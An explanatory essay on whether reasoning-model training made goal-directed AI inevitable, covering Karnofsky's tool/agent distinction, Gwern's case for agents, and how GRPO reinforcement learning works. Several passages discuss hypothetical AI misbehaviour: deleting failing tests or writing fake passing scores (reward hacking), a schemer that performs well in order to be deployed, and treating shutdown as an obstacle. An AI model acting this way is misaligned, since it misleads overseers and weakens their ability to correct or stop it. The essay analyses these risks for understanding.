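# The case that goal-directed AI became unavoidable after reasoning-model training

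## Tools, agents and reasoning models

Goal-directed AI is software that keeps working towards a result, choosing its own steps and changing them when something gets in the way. Most software, such as a spreadsheet or a search engine, returns an output and waits. For more than a decade, people who worried about advanced AI argued over whether the most capable systems would be goal-directed, and whether developers had any choice in the matter. In late 2024, AI companies began to train language models (the text-generating programs behind products such as ChatGPT) by rewarding them for reaching correct results, and many writers concluded that goal-directed AI could no longer be avoided. Whether they were right depends on what the new training did, what they meant by "avoided", and the distinction between tools and agents, which is older than language models.

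### Karnofsky's tool and agent

The distinction between tools and agents comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI far more intelligent than people. The Institute expected such an AI to have a utility function, a measure of how good each possible outcome is, and to reshape the world to maximise it. Karnofsky thought the Institute had simply assumed this, and the software he knew did not work that way.

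Google Maps was his example of a tool. It scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then shows the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change a setting to get another, or ignore it. Maps doesn't have the goal of getting the driver anywhere, so deceiving the user would serve no purpose.

Karnofsky summarised this as two short sets of instructions. A tool (1) calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given the data it has, and (2) reports the calculation in a form people can use, including the likely consequences and the next-best options. An agent does the same calculation but then executes the action. The two differ only in step 2, and Karnofsky argued that in most software, programmers can separate the steps and write the second one either way. IBM's Watson spoke its answers when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well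 have displayed its top candidates with their scores. He therefore thought a tool should be the "default picture" of a general AI, though he admitted he was not highly confident that intelligence always divides into these two steps.

Karnofsky considered the objection that a system may need more data to score its options well, and that fetching data is itself an action. This objection has since become more pressing. He answered that a tool takes its data as given, or has a fixed set of safe queries it may run, and otherwise reports what further data would help. People could loosen the restrictions gradually, one domain at a time, once they had seen that this worked. This approach is fine for route planning but much harder to apply to repairing software, because finding out what is wrong with a program often means running it, changing something and running it again.

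### Three kinds of training

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in existing text. The developer runs the model over web pages, books and articles, and adjusts its internal numbers to make the correct token slightly more likely next time. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens for one base model, as Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues report in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A model fresh from pretraining can continue almost any document plausibly, but it has not been scored on whether the continuation gets anything done.

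Fine-tuning on human preferences turns this text predictor into something that answers questions. Developers usually start by training it to imitate good replies to sample requests. *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (Understanding AI, 2025) describes the next step, in which human raters compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict the raters' choices and uses its scores to train the chatbot to give responses people would prefer. OpenAI had this technique before it released ChatGPT in 2022. The technique is a form of reinforcement learning, the general name for training by trial and reward, so claims that reinforcement learning arrived in 2024 are mistaken. But it rewards replies that people like, and these can be wrong when the problem is hard.

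Outcome-based reinforcement learning replaces raters' preferences with a check on the result. The model produces a complete attempt at a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. For mathematics, DeepSeek's model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, the checker ran the code against prepared tests. Researchers call a score that a program can compute like this a verifiable reward. In the purest version of DeepSeek's method, the only other reward was for correct formatting, and nobody graded the reasoning itself. Much of the later dispute about goals starts from the fact that this training reinforces whatever approach led to a successful result.

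### Why chatbots looked like tools

The chatbots of 2022 and 2023, which had been through pretraining and preference training, seemed to fit Karnofsky's description well. They responded to users with text, and the users decided what to do with it. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter, that it wanted to break its rules and escape the chatbox, and it urged him to leave his wife, but it took no action beyond writing these messages. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five rounds.

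Chatbots fit Karnofsky's idea of a tool less well than they seemed to. Google Maps has a scoring rule that its designers wrote and can inspect. A chatbot recommends something without a table of scored options that it could display, and Karnofsky's case for the safety of tools depended heavily on people being able to see that table. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, also raises the possibility that a sufficiently intelligent tool would contain its own planners. He had considered this mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, could play the part of an agent after training only on prediction.

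In April 2023, two projects called AutoGPT and BabyAGI attracted a burst of attention by trying to turn GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, into an agent. They called the model in a loop. The first prompt gave it a goal, such as planning a week of meals, and asked for a to-do list, and later prompts had it work through the list one item at a time. The results were mostly poor. GPT-4 could write a reasonable list, but then it would make a small mistake, fail to correct it and drift away from the goal. One early reviewer found that BabyAGI kept revising the first task and never reached the second. Most users had given up by the end of 2023.

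Understanding AI traces AutoGPT's failure on long tasks to a known weakness of imitation learning. Around 2009, Stephane Ross, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, trained a neural network to copy his own driving in a kart-racing video game. Because Ross drove well, his recordings contained almost no examples of a kart near the edge of the track. When the network drifted slightly, it had little training for the situation and made larger errors until the kart left the road. Long tasks give a language model many chances to drift in the same way. This explanation is plausible, though nobody tested it on AutoGPT. If it is right, chatbots remained tools in 2023 partly because nobody could yet build a good agent out of one. Better training removes that limit, so it is a weak safeguard.

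### o1, o3 and R1

The better training reached the public in three steps over about four months.

OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 was new in its use of large-scale reinforcement learning on a long chain of thought, the working that the model writes out before its answer, and its accuracy rose both with more training and with more time spent on each problem. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, against 12% for its predecessor GPT-4o. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, suggested that one way to think of o1 is as a specialised extension of a familiar trick, telling a model to "think step by step". Unlike a model that is only prompted to do this, o1 was trained to do it.

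OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of unfamiliar puzzles designed to be hard to solve by memorisation, where GPT-4o had scored 5%. With about 172 times the computation, o3 reached 87.5%. These figures need some caution because OpenAI had trained the model on three quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and the o3 it released the following April was a different version. In December, only safety researchers could apply for access, Fortune (2024) reported. The announcement still set expectations, and VentureBeat quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling it "the beginning of the next phase of AI".

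DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, a model that anyone could download, and a paper showing that outcome-based reinforcement learning could produce long, self-correcting reasoning without any human-written reasoning to imitate. The evidence came from R1-Zero, an experimental model whose AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so for R1 the company added worked examples, further fine-tuning and preference training.

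All three are reasoning models, which are language models trained, usually by outcome-based reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. That does not make them agents. R1 as released could not use tools such as a calculator or a search engine. Guo and colleagues list this among its limitations, but they expected the next version to fix it because building a training environment for tool use is "not hard". In its April 2025 announcement of the public o3, OpenAI (2025) said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model when and how to use tools, and described the result as a step towards "a more agentic ChatGPT". Going from reasoning to acting was therefore a small step, but developers still had to decide to take it.

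### One failing program

Suppose a programmer's payroll software starts failing its tests, which automatically check its output against the correct figures. She asks an AI system to fix the software.

A programmer using a 2023 chatbot pastes in her code and the error message, and the chatbot suggests a correction. She reads it, copies it into the file and runs the tests. If they fail again, she comes back with the new error. This is tool AI, because the system computes and reports while she decides what to do and does it. A reasoning model without tools, like the original R1, changes this less than one might expect. It may produce thousands of tokens of working, drop its first idea and find a better one, but its output is still text for her to read.

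An agent product takes a coding request in a single sentence. It opens the files, runs the tests, edits the code, reruns the tests and keeps going without asking the user to approve each step. Cursor, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are commercial systems of this type.

The language model inside such a product still only emits text. The scaffold, which is the ordinary software around the model, turns that text into actions and gives the model tools, memory and a loop of acting and observing. It sends the model the user's request and a list of permitted commands. When the model's output contains a command, such as one to run the tests, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the text so far and calls the model again. AutoGPT was a scaffold, and so is Codex CLI, which OpenAI published openly alongside o3 and called "a minimal interface" between its models and people's computers. So Karnofsky's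 separable second step does exist in modern systems, but it is only a small layer of software. A developer can leave it out, but anyone else with access to the model can put it back. AutoGPT's record suggests, however, that the loop achieves little unless the model is good at long tasks.

Suppose the payroll program needs a code library that is missing from this machine. A fixed script that patches and tests would stop at the error. A goal-directed system keeps working towards a result when circumstances change, so it would install the library or, if the network were down, rewrite the function so that it doesn't need the library. Goal-directed behaviour can be observed from outside the system, and it comes in degrees.

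Goal-directed cognition is internal processing that represents an outcome, here the tests passing, and selects edits for their effect on that outcome. Behaviour alone does not show whether a model has it. Practice on many thousands of repairs might instead leave the model with a large set of habits (if a library is missing, install it; if a data type is wrong, convert it) that together closely resemble pursuit of a goal. The difference may never show in familiar work, but it could matter a good deal when none of the habits apply and a planner would keep looking for a solution. It also matters which outcome the system represents. The programmer wants correct wages, but the tests check only some of the figures, so a system that selected actions purely for their effect on the tests might delete a failing test instead of fixing the code.

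### Three strengths of the claim

People who call agents inevitable can mean different things. The mildest claim is that incentives create strong pressure to adopt agents. This is the core of Gwern's reply to Karnofsky, which argues that people want results more than advice about how to get them, and that systems able to act will also become more intelligent. He grants that regulation or fear of disaster might slow the adoption of agents or even stop it, "but the pressure will always be there".

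Conditional inevitability is a stronger claim, which holds that agents follow unless developers coordinate. On this view, one company's restraint changes little because its rivals carry on. People made an early form of this argument to Karnofsky in 2012, saying that teams would build agents to gain power and outrace each other. He replied that if this were true, the appropriate response would be security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents.

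Strict inevitability is the claim that agents will emerge whatever anyone does, even if laboratories and governments act together. It is much harder to establish than strong pressure or conditional inevitability, since one workable agreement that people could have reached would refute it. Writers often support it with the same facts that support the two milder claims. Rising revenue from coding agents, for example, is good evidence of pressure but very weak evidence on whether a joint halt would have held.

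## The argument that goal-directed AI is unavoidable

Gwern wrote most of "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" before GPT-3 existed, and later versions of the argument follow its outline. Gwern gives one economic reason to expect agents to beat tools and one reason based on how systems learn.

### Gwern's case for agents

The economic reason rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when one part of it speeds up. If human review takes a fraction h of the total time, and the software doing the rest becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

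1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

The overall speedup can't exceed 1/h, however large s becomes. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where firms buy and sell in fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, h is 0.5, and even infinitely fast software can only double the firm's speed.

The pressure to drop the review also grows as the software improves. Suppose a program takes ten minutes to write a report and a person takes ten minutes to check it. Dropping the check halves the total time. Once the program needs only one minute, dropping the check cuts the total from eleven minutes to one.

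Amdahl's law covers the time one task takes, so a company can reduce its effect by having several people review different reports at once, or by checking only a sample. The law also doesn't account for the errors reviewers catch. Gwern answers that human checkers eventually add more errors than they remove. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By around 2007, the humans' own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. But a chess player finds out quickly whether overruling the computer was a good idea. A mistake in payroll software might take months to surface, so a company would have much less evidence about when its reviewers had stopped being useful.

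YouTube is a better commercial example. It used to recommend videos by predicting what a user would watch next, then switched to a reinforcement learning algorithm that accounted for each recommendation's later effects. The lead researcher called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. This is good evidence that a company can gain from the switch, though YouTube chose the measure of improvement and its users may have wanted something else.

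Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can decide to do nothing except communicate, in which case it is a tool. So if T is the set of strategies open to a tool and A is the set open to an agent, A contains everything in T. The best strategy in A therefore scores at least as well as the best strategy in T, whatever V we use to score them:

max V over A ≥ max V over T.

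This is correct, but it compares the best strategies in each set, and training may not find them. Gwern says the agent needs both enough data to learn where acting doesn't help and a long enough horizon for exploring to bring a net gain. Suppose an agent spends an hour testing each of twenty database settings, and the best one saves a minute a day. The experiment would take more than three years to save as much time as it used. If the company plans to replace the database next year, a tool that leaves the settings alone does better.

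Harmful actions are a bigger problem for the proof. If one of the twenty settings erases the database, trying it isn't worthwhile over any horizon, so the agent has to know beforehand to avoid it. The choice of V matters too, since an agent scored on the payroll tests could raise V by deleting one. A buyer may also value a tool because it cannot act, a guarantee that an agent capable of restraint doesn't provide. Even if these objections fail, the proof allows tools and agents to tie, and Gwern accepts that someone could agree with it and still think them equally intelligent.

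Gwern uses evidence about learning to break the tie. The standard toy problem is finding the cut-off between two categories on a line. A learner given random labelled examples needs a number of them proportional to 1/ε to reduce its error to ε. A learner that picks its own examples can halve the remaining interval each time, so it needs only about log(1/ε). For an error of one in a thousand, that means about ten examples instead of roughly a thousand. Gwern's most famous case is AlphaGo, which reached professional level at Go by predicting human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself.

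These are good reasons to think that reinforcement learning produces more capable systems, but much weaker reasons to think that the finished system has to act in the world. Most of Gwern's examples are choices made inside a computation or during training, such as which part of an image to examine or which data to request. A developer could use all of them to build something that only answers questions. Gwern uses the word "agent" so broadly that even Google Maps might qualify, because drivers who follow its routes change the traffic it then measures, and Google presumably keeps adjusting it to increase usage. If Maps is an agent, agents were everywhere long before 2024, and calling them unavoidable isn't very interesting. Gwern also lists a dissent by Eric Drexler, who argued in 2019 that narrow tools would win economically despite the advantages of agency.

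### Five premises

Applied to reasoning models, the argument has five premises:

1. Capability: outcome-based reinforcement learning gives language models abilities that training on prediction alone does not.
2. Goals: this training makes the resulting systems goal-directed.
3. Value: agents are worth more than tools to the people who pay for them.
4. Spread: one developer's restraint does not keep the method from others.
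5. Coordination: no collective arrangement among developers or governments could stop the method or redirect it.

The claim that there is strong pressure toward goal-directed AI requires the fewest of these premises, and it can be supported in two ways. A developer might build agents on purpose because customers will pay more for them, which requires the value premise and models good enough to do the work. Or a developer might want only better answers and get a goal-directed system as a by-product, which requires both the capability and goals premises. The commercial pressure would therefore remain even if the goals premise were false, because companies would still sell products that behave in a goal-directed way, regardless of their internal workings.

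The claim of conditional inevitability also requires the premise that the method spreads, because a company that was the only one to have it could refuse to use it despite enormous pressure.

Strict inevitability also requires the coordination premise, which must cover more than the failure of a worldwide ban, because governments might instead limit how long agents can run unsupervised or keep them out of certain kinds of work. Each added premise also makes the conclusion less certain. Someone who is 90% sure of strong pressure, 90% sure of spread given that pressure, and 90% sure of the coordination premise given both should be only about 73% sure of strict inevitability.

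### Reactions to o1 and o3

In *o1 is a bad idea* (2024), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argued that language models had made part of the safety problem easier by absorbing ordinary human concepts from text. When asked for a plan to eliminate cancer, for example, GPT-4 doesn't propose exterminating all life. But OpenAI's training of o1 could also reward patterns of text that people can't follow. With this training, Demski thought, developers would again have to specify exactly what they want or risk catastrophe.

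The claim of inevitability came from Demski's readers. One wrote that the move to reinforcement learning "seems inevitable to me", because training models on the tasks users want done is a more efficient way to make money than training them on internet text. Another commenter ranked four designs, from a lightly fine-tuned chatbot in a scaffold to a model that reasons in numbers no person can read. He predicted that each design would be more capable and less safe than the one before, and that companies would "gleefully" take every step. But he thought that enough research, done quickly, might keep companies for some time at the second design, a model trained to produce long chains of thought, with extra techniques to keep those chains honest.

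The bluntest statement of this argument came about a month later, in the comments on *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people across most intellectual work. The post's author wanted laboratories to stick with models trained on text and human preferences, which he thought were relatively safe because they imitate people and have little reason to plan ahead. He didn't mind developers putting these models in elaborate scaffolds, but he worried about rewarding models for solving hard problems, because that trains them to plan.

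A commenter named Seth told him he was "absolutely right" and that there was "approximately a 0% chance" of humanity stopping at pure language models. Seth argued that OpenAI would continue unless legislation stopped it, and that legislation was unlikely because rewarding correct answers sounds harmless. He said that turning a clever model into an agent takes little more than a prompt telling it to keep pursuing a goal with the tools it has. He also expected people to build agents even where this was illegal, or move to a country that allowed it, because they want a system that does their work.

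Seth's confidence covers both putting a loop around an existing model and training a more capable one. Plausibly, no law could stop people from adding loops to models they already have. Training a more capable model takes far more money and computing equipment, so a law might have more effect there. If people could only run illegal loops around weaker models, that would be a different outcome from the one he predicted. A 0% estimate also requires near-certainty about politics, and his only evidence for that was the weakness of the public case in 2024.

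In reply, the post's author agreed that a ban was "a very tall order", that models without this training would probably be much weaker, and that incentives would push more laboratories towards it. But he did not consider goal-directed AI strictly inevitable, because he had the impression that policymakers might be open to restrictions under the right conditions, and he considered weaker AI an advantage.

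A machine learning researcher in the same thread did not regret the new training. He imagined teaching arithmetic to two models. The large one learns to answer in a single step, and nobody can see how. The small one can't do this, so its developer rewards it for working through the problem in text, and it ends up just as accurate. He preferred the small model because people can read its working and check it. The author answered that this comparison holds capability fixed, whereas his own main concern was to avoid reaching a dangerous level of capability. Their disagreement depends largely on whether laboratories would use the new training to reach the same abilities more transparently or to go further, and also on whether the written working remains an accurate record of the model's reasoning under training.

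The online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives two reasons to expect strong pressure toward goal-directed AI. *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, so engineers can't get docile tools just by wanting them. It adds that laboratories are deliberately building agents anyway, because users want them and investors are excited. Yudkowsky and Soares deeply regret this and call for an international halt, which would be pointless if goal-directed AI were strictly inevitable.

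### Inevitable AGI is a different claim

In December 2024, days after OpenAI announced o3, the legal scholars Frazier, Rozenshtein and Salib (2024) argued in *OpenAI's Latest Model Shows AGI Is Inevitable* that AGI was certain to arrive. They relied on o3's ARC-AGI score and on how quickly earlier breakthroughs had spread, noting that openly available models had matched or exceeded GPT-3 within two years of its release.

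Their argument is about how capable AI systems will become and how widely they will spread, so it doesn't settle whether those systems will be agents. A system could solve every ARC-AGI puzzle while leaving all decisions to people, like one of Karnofsky's tools. AutoGPT pursued goals but was a weak system. So someone could be sure that AGI is coming but doubt that it must be goal-directed. They could also expect agents to be everywhere without expecting any of them to amount to AGI.

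Frazier and colleagues also argued that AGI should be regulated because it is "inevitable". They wanted Congress to act before the technology was everywhere, and called for international coordination to prevent a race to the bottom on safety. In their view, people can't choose whether AGI arrives but can influence what form it takes and how safely developers build it.

### Mechanize and the false choice

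Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of the San Francisco startup Mechanize, give the clearest statement of strict inevitability in *The future of AI is already written*. They call the choice between creating agents that automate entire jobs and tools that assist people "a false choice". They argue that agents that fully replace human labour will inevitably exist because tools can't match their usefulness. In their view, the only real decision is whether to speed up the arrival of these agents or wait for somebody else to build them. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but can't stop from reaching the valley floor.

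Their example is cleaning a room. Giving a cleaner a vacuum or a robotic arm makes the work easier, but each room still needs a person. If a robot can do the whole job, a factory can make a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. The need for a person therefore limits how much work can happen at once, in addition to the limit on speed that Gwern describes.

The example supports the value premise well but doesn't establish the coordination premise, for which Barnett and colleagues rely on the history of other technologies. They also make very little use of the events of 2024. Reinforcement learning plays no part in the essay, so its conclusion would be about as well supported if o1 had never existed. The conclusion also goes well beyond goal-directed AI, since companies could use agents for years in software or customer service without replacing human labour across the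 whole economy.

The founders' version of "inevitable" is hard to test because it allows for delay. If governments held back autonomous agents for thirty years, the founders could say that the agents were still coming. Someone who fears these systems might want little more than thirty years to make them safe. The founders also care about timing, since they urge people to hasten automation. If a startup can speed it up, other people can presumably slow it down.

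They welcome full automation, which they expect to bring medical cures and great abundance, and they write that "we should be glad" that little can stop it. They also have a commercial interest in it. Mechanize builds training environments that simulate real work, such as debugging an application, and sells them to leading AI laboratories for reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* quotes co-founder Tamay Besiroglu as saying that the company's goal is "to fully automate work". The essay ends with a recruitment notice. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and the founders may well have started the company because they already believed it. But a laboratory that accepts the argument has less reason to hold back and more reason to buy Mechanize's training environments.

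### Races and weaker claims

By 2026, proponents had also described how competition might lead to strongly goal-directed systems. In the simplest scenario, the leading laboratory trains its models on long tasks so that they can speed up its own AI research. In another, the leader holds back but a rival does not, and the rival's research accelerates until it takes the lead. In a more elaborate scenario, the leader holds back, stays ahead and uses its models to advise the government on how to stop everyone else. But the leader has not trained these models to be effective over long periods, so their advice is poor, the restrictions are weak, and someone else eventually builds a strongly goal-directed system.

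The rival scenario illustrates the spread premise, and it is plausible wherever competitors are close behind. The government adviser scenario is much weaker. It assumes that the quality of regulation depends on how goal-directed the government's AI advisers are, but governments have negotiated arms treaties without any such advisers. The same reasoning also allows a better outcome, in which the leader gives up some of its advantage to build less goal-directed systems and governments give it more time.

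Many people fear these scenarios because of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would pursue the same means, such as money, computing power and not being switched off. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) concludes that none of the leading defences of this idea establishes a version strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity. If he is right, there is less reason to fear goal-directed AI, but it could still be just as hard to avoid.

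Researchers at Google DeepMind, which has a strong commercial interest in building agents, make a more modest claim than Mechanize does. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) accept that a system could in theory be superhumanly intelligent without pursuing goals of its own. But they think the most influential systems are likely to be autonomous, because human oversight is slow and expensive and there is strong economic pressure to reduce it. Their reasoning is close to Gwern's trading example.

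Genewein and colleagues are also less sure than Mechanize that coordination will fail. They call harmonised international rules an elusive and "perhaps unrealistic" target, and they note that countries that adopt powerful technologies tend to outlast those that refuse them. But they consider a deliberate slowdown plausible. They suggest that a large enough accident could change public opinion and the law so much that further scaling became politically or commercially impossible, though still technically feasible.

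## How outcome-based reinforcement learning could produce goals

The goals premise is that outcome-based reinforcement learning makes the models it trains goal-directed. Judging this premise requires knowing what a training step changes in the model, and DeepSeek published enough detail about R1-Zero to trace a step from start to finish.

### One training step

DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which many open research projects have since adopted. Each step has four parts:

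1. The model writes several separate attempts at the same problem. They differ because the software picks each token partly at random from the model's likely continuations.
2. A checker gives each attempt a verifiable reward, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training program calculates each attempt's advantage, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of its group.
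4. The program adjusts the model so that every token in an attempt with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token in an attempt with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

The advantage of attempt i is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the group's rewards are:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation).

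Suppose the model makes four attempts to repair the payroll program from earlier, and only the first passes the tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √0.1875, or about 0.433. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. These figures use the standard deviation formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the number of attempts. Another common formula divides by one less than that number and gives advantages of +1.5 and −0.5.

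If three of the four attempts had passed, each success would have received only +0.58 and the failure −1.73. Training therefore reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

The model learns nothing about the problem from a group of four attempts that all fail or all succeed. Every reward equals the average, so the top of the fraction is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, so developers add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026) explains. *DAPO* (2025) discards such groups and samples new ones until the batch is full.

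The model has to succeed occasionally before training can help. DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts per question, so if a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, only about 1.6% of those groups will contain a success. Training can still reach behaviour that was very rare at first, because each update makes the next success more likely. But it selects from what the model already does, and a model trained on millions of accounts of people planning, failing and trying again already does some planning and retrying.

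The selection is crude because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. A pointless detour in a successful repair therefore gets as much reinforcement as the edit that fixed the program. Training relies on many attempts to separate useful steps from useless ones. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts.

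GRPO also limits how much the model can change. It stops adjusting a token's probability once that probability has changed by a set ratio, and it includes a small penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company replaced the reference copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift from its pretrained habits without stopping it.

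### What prediction leaves out

Pretraining uses a different score. For a document with tokens x_1 to x_T, the model's loss is

−Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

which is small when the model gave a high probability to each token that actually came next. The earlier tokens are fixed, because somebody wrote the document before training began.

Suppose a model is being trained to predict a programmer's log of a repair. The log would be easier to predict if she had run the tests at the start, because the model could then use the error message to predict what she would change. But the model can't make her run the tests, and its loss on each token depends only on the probability it gave to the token she wrote. Training on prediction therefore doesn't reward a model for changing what comes later. It can still teach a model to imitate people who act to change what comes later, since predicting a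 chess game well means predicting moves that the players chose in order to win.

In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model continues text that it wrote itself, so its early steps can affect the result. Suppose a model runs the tests first in half of its repair attempts, and passes 40% of the time when it does and 20% when it doesn't. Attempts that begin with the tests do 10 points better than the 30% average and the others do 10 points worse, so running the tests first becomes more common over many groups of attempts. A comment that doesn't affect the pass rate becomes more likely after some groups and less likely after others, and these changes roughly cancel. Training thus reinforces an early step for its effect on the result, even though nobody labelled the step as useful.

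The same update works when the model uses tools over many turns. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) applies it to mathematical reasoning with tools, giving one reward for each whole sequence of reasoning and tool use. *DeepDiver* (2025) applies it to web search. In a software task, a command might create a file that the model needs thirty turns later. If having the file makes success more likely, training reinforces the command.

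How far back this credit reaches depends on the reward scheme. Reinforcement learning algorithms often credit an action with its return, the sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that developers of language models usually give a single reward at the end of an episode, so every action has the same return. The first command in a long repair gets as much credit as the last. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away would instead count for less than 1% of its value.

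Outcome-based reinforcement learning can reinforce results the developer didn't intend. For example, deleting a failing test can get the same reinforcement as fixing the code. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks as judges on reasoning tasks because it worried about this problem, known as reward hacking. It used them for general helpfulness in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because training against them for longer risked reward hacking.

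### From rewarded outcomes to pursued outcomes

This shows that training favours steps that lead to rewarded results. Proponents of the goals premise also infer that the model will come to pursue results. They argue, roughly, that no developer can give a model a separate habit for every obstacle it might meet in a wide range of long tasks. A general procedure that represents the desired result and looks for steps towards it would help with all these tasks, so success on any of them would strengthen it, whereas a habit that helps only with payroll software would get stronger only on payroll tasks.

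Proponents expect this effect to grow along three dimensions:

- **The share of computing power spent on reinforcement learning.** Prediction and imitation leave a model inclined to continue text as its author might have. The more reinforcement learning follows, the more this inclination should give way.
- **The length of the tasks.** In a very short task, a step matters mostly for its own merits. In a long one, its later effects matter more.
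- **The breadth of problem-solving.** Varied tasks, especially ones where the model has to respond to the real world, make it more likely that a result-seeking approach carries over from one kind of work to another.

Breadth seems the most important of these. A long task may require no planning: a fixed routine could convert ten thousand files from one format to another. The share of computing power is also only a rough guide to how much a model changes, because prediction provides a correct answer for every token, whereas R1-Zero received little more than one score for each attempt, which could run to 65,536 tokens.

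DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on a narrow range of tasks in mathematics, programming and logic, and found its performance limited in writing and in answering open-ended questions. Even people who expect strongly goal-directed AI think this sort of training can be extended somewhat before it becomes dangerous. Pretraining comes first and seems to shape a model deeply, and a generally helpful character does little to hinder a model when it is solving equations. They expect laboratories to extend the training to the point of danger because customers need longer and broader tasks done. That is a prediction about companies, and the update rule provides no evidence for it.

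### What the reward might instil

Very different models could score equally well in training, which weakens the inference. Redwood Research describes three possibilities. A model might have a patchwork of habits that together score well. It might seek reward itself within the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. Or it might have a lasting goal of its own and score well in order to be deployed and pursue that goal. Redwood Research calls this third kind of model a schemer.

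Suppose the payroll agent discovers that it can write a passing score directly into the training record. A model seeking reward would do it, while a schemer would do it only if that improved its chances of being deployed. A model with a mix of habits would probably keep editing code, unless its habits included tampering with records.

Before an opportunity like that arises, all three might behave identically, and the update would not favor any of them. Redwood Research suggests that training might favor a single goal because it applies in every task, and that the extra reasoning a schemer needs might weaken because it isn't useful in training. These are guesses about what neural networks learn easily, and Redwood Research considers it far from certain that training will produce reward-seekers or their close relatives.

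The AI safety researcher Alex Turner has argued that a model trained with reward need not seek reward. In GRPO, the advantage is a number that scales the updates to the model, and the model doesn't see it while writing. When the model repairs code successfully, the update strengthens whatever processing of the code, error messages and test results led to the right edits. That processing could include looking for the line that caused the error without any thought of a score. Turner gives the example of an AI whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the AI puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the AI's tendencies to recognise rubbish and pick it up, which don't amount to a desire to press the button.

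Turner argues that selecting for reward in training need not produce models that seek it, just as evolution selected for passing on genes but produced people who use contraception. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies it. If passing tests and correct wages always went together in training, a model with the goal of correct wages would do as well as one with the goal of a high score.

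Gwern disagrees, and told Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong. Turner's argument does cover the type of updates DeepSeek used, since GRPO is a simplified relative of the algorithms he was discussing. But Turner has conceded that in 2022 he overlooked the fact that language models are trained on text about reinforcement learning before they undergo it, so they may already have thoughts about reward that it could strengthen. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

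Reward hacking doesn't settle this disagreement. An agent that deletes a failing test might be seeking reward, trying to get the remaining tests to pass, or following a habit of removing whatever causes errors. Turner argues that the goal need not be reward, which leaves open the possibility that a model will pursue some other goal very effectively.

### Do long tasks require wanting?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that more effective AIs are also more driven. The argument starts from the unpredictability of long tasks. If each of twenty steps can turn out three ways, a complete plan needs about 3.5 billion branches, too many to write in advance. A system that reliably finishes such a task has to notice each obstacle, get around it and resume working toward the same result. It therefore behaves as though it wants the result, whatever is happening inside it. On this view, the system's target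 might also differ from the one its developers trained it on, and their attempt to shut it down would be another obstacle.

The first part of this argument is nearly true by the definition of goal-directed behaviour. The part about shutdown needs much more support. An agent that rewrites a function because a library is missing, then stops when the programmer tells it to, has done everything the long task required. Critics point out that a system can be very good at working out how to achieve X without caring about X. The scaffold can prompt it for the best next action after each surprise. The persistence then belongs to the system and scaffold together, and people can change its target from X to Y by changing the prompt.

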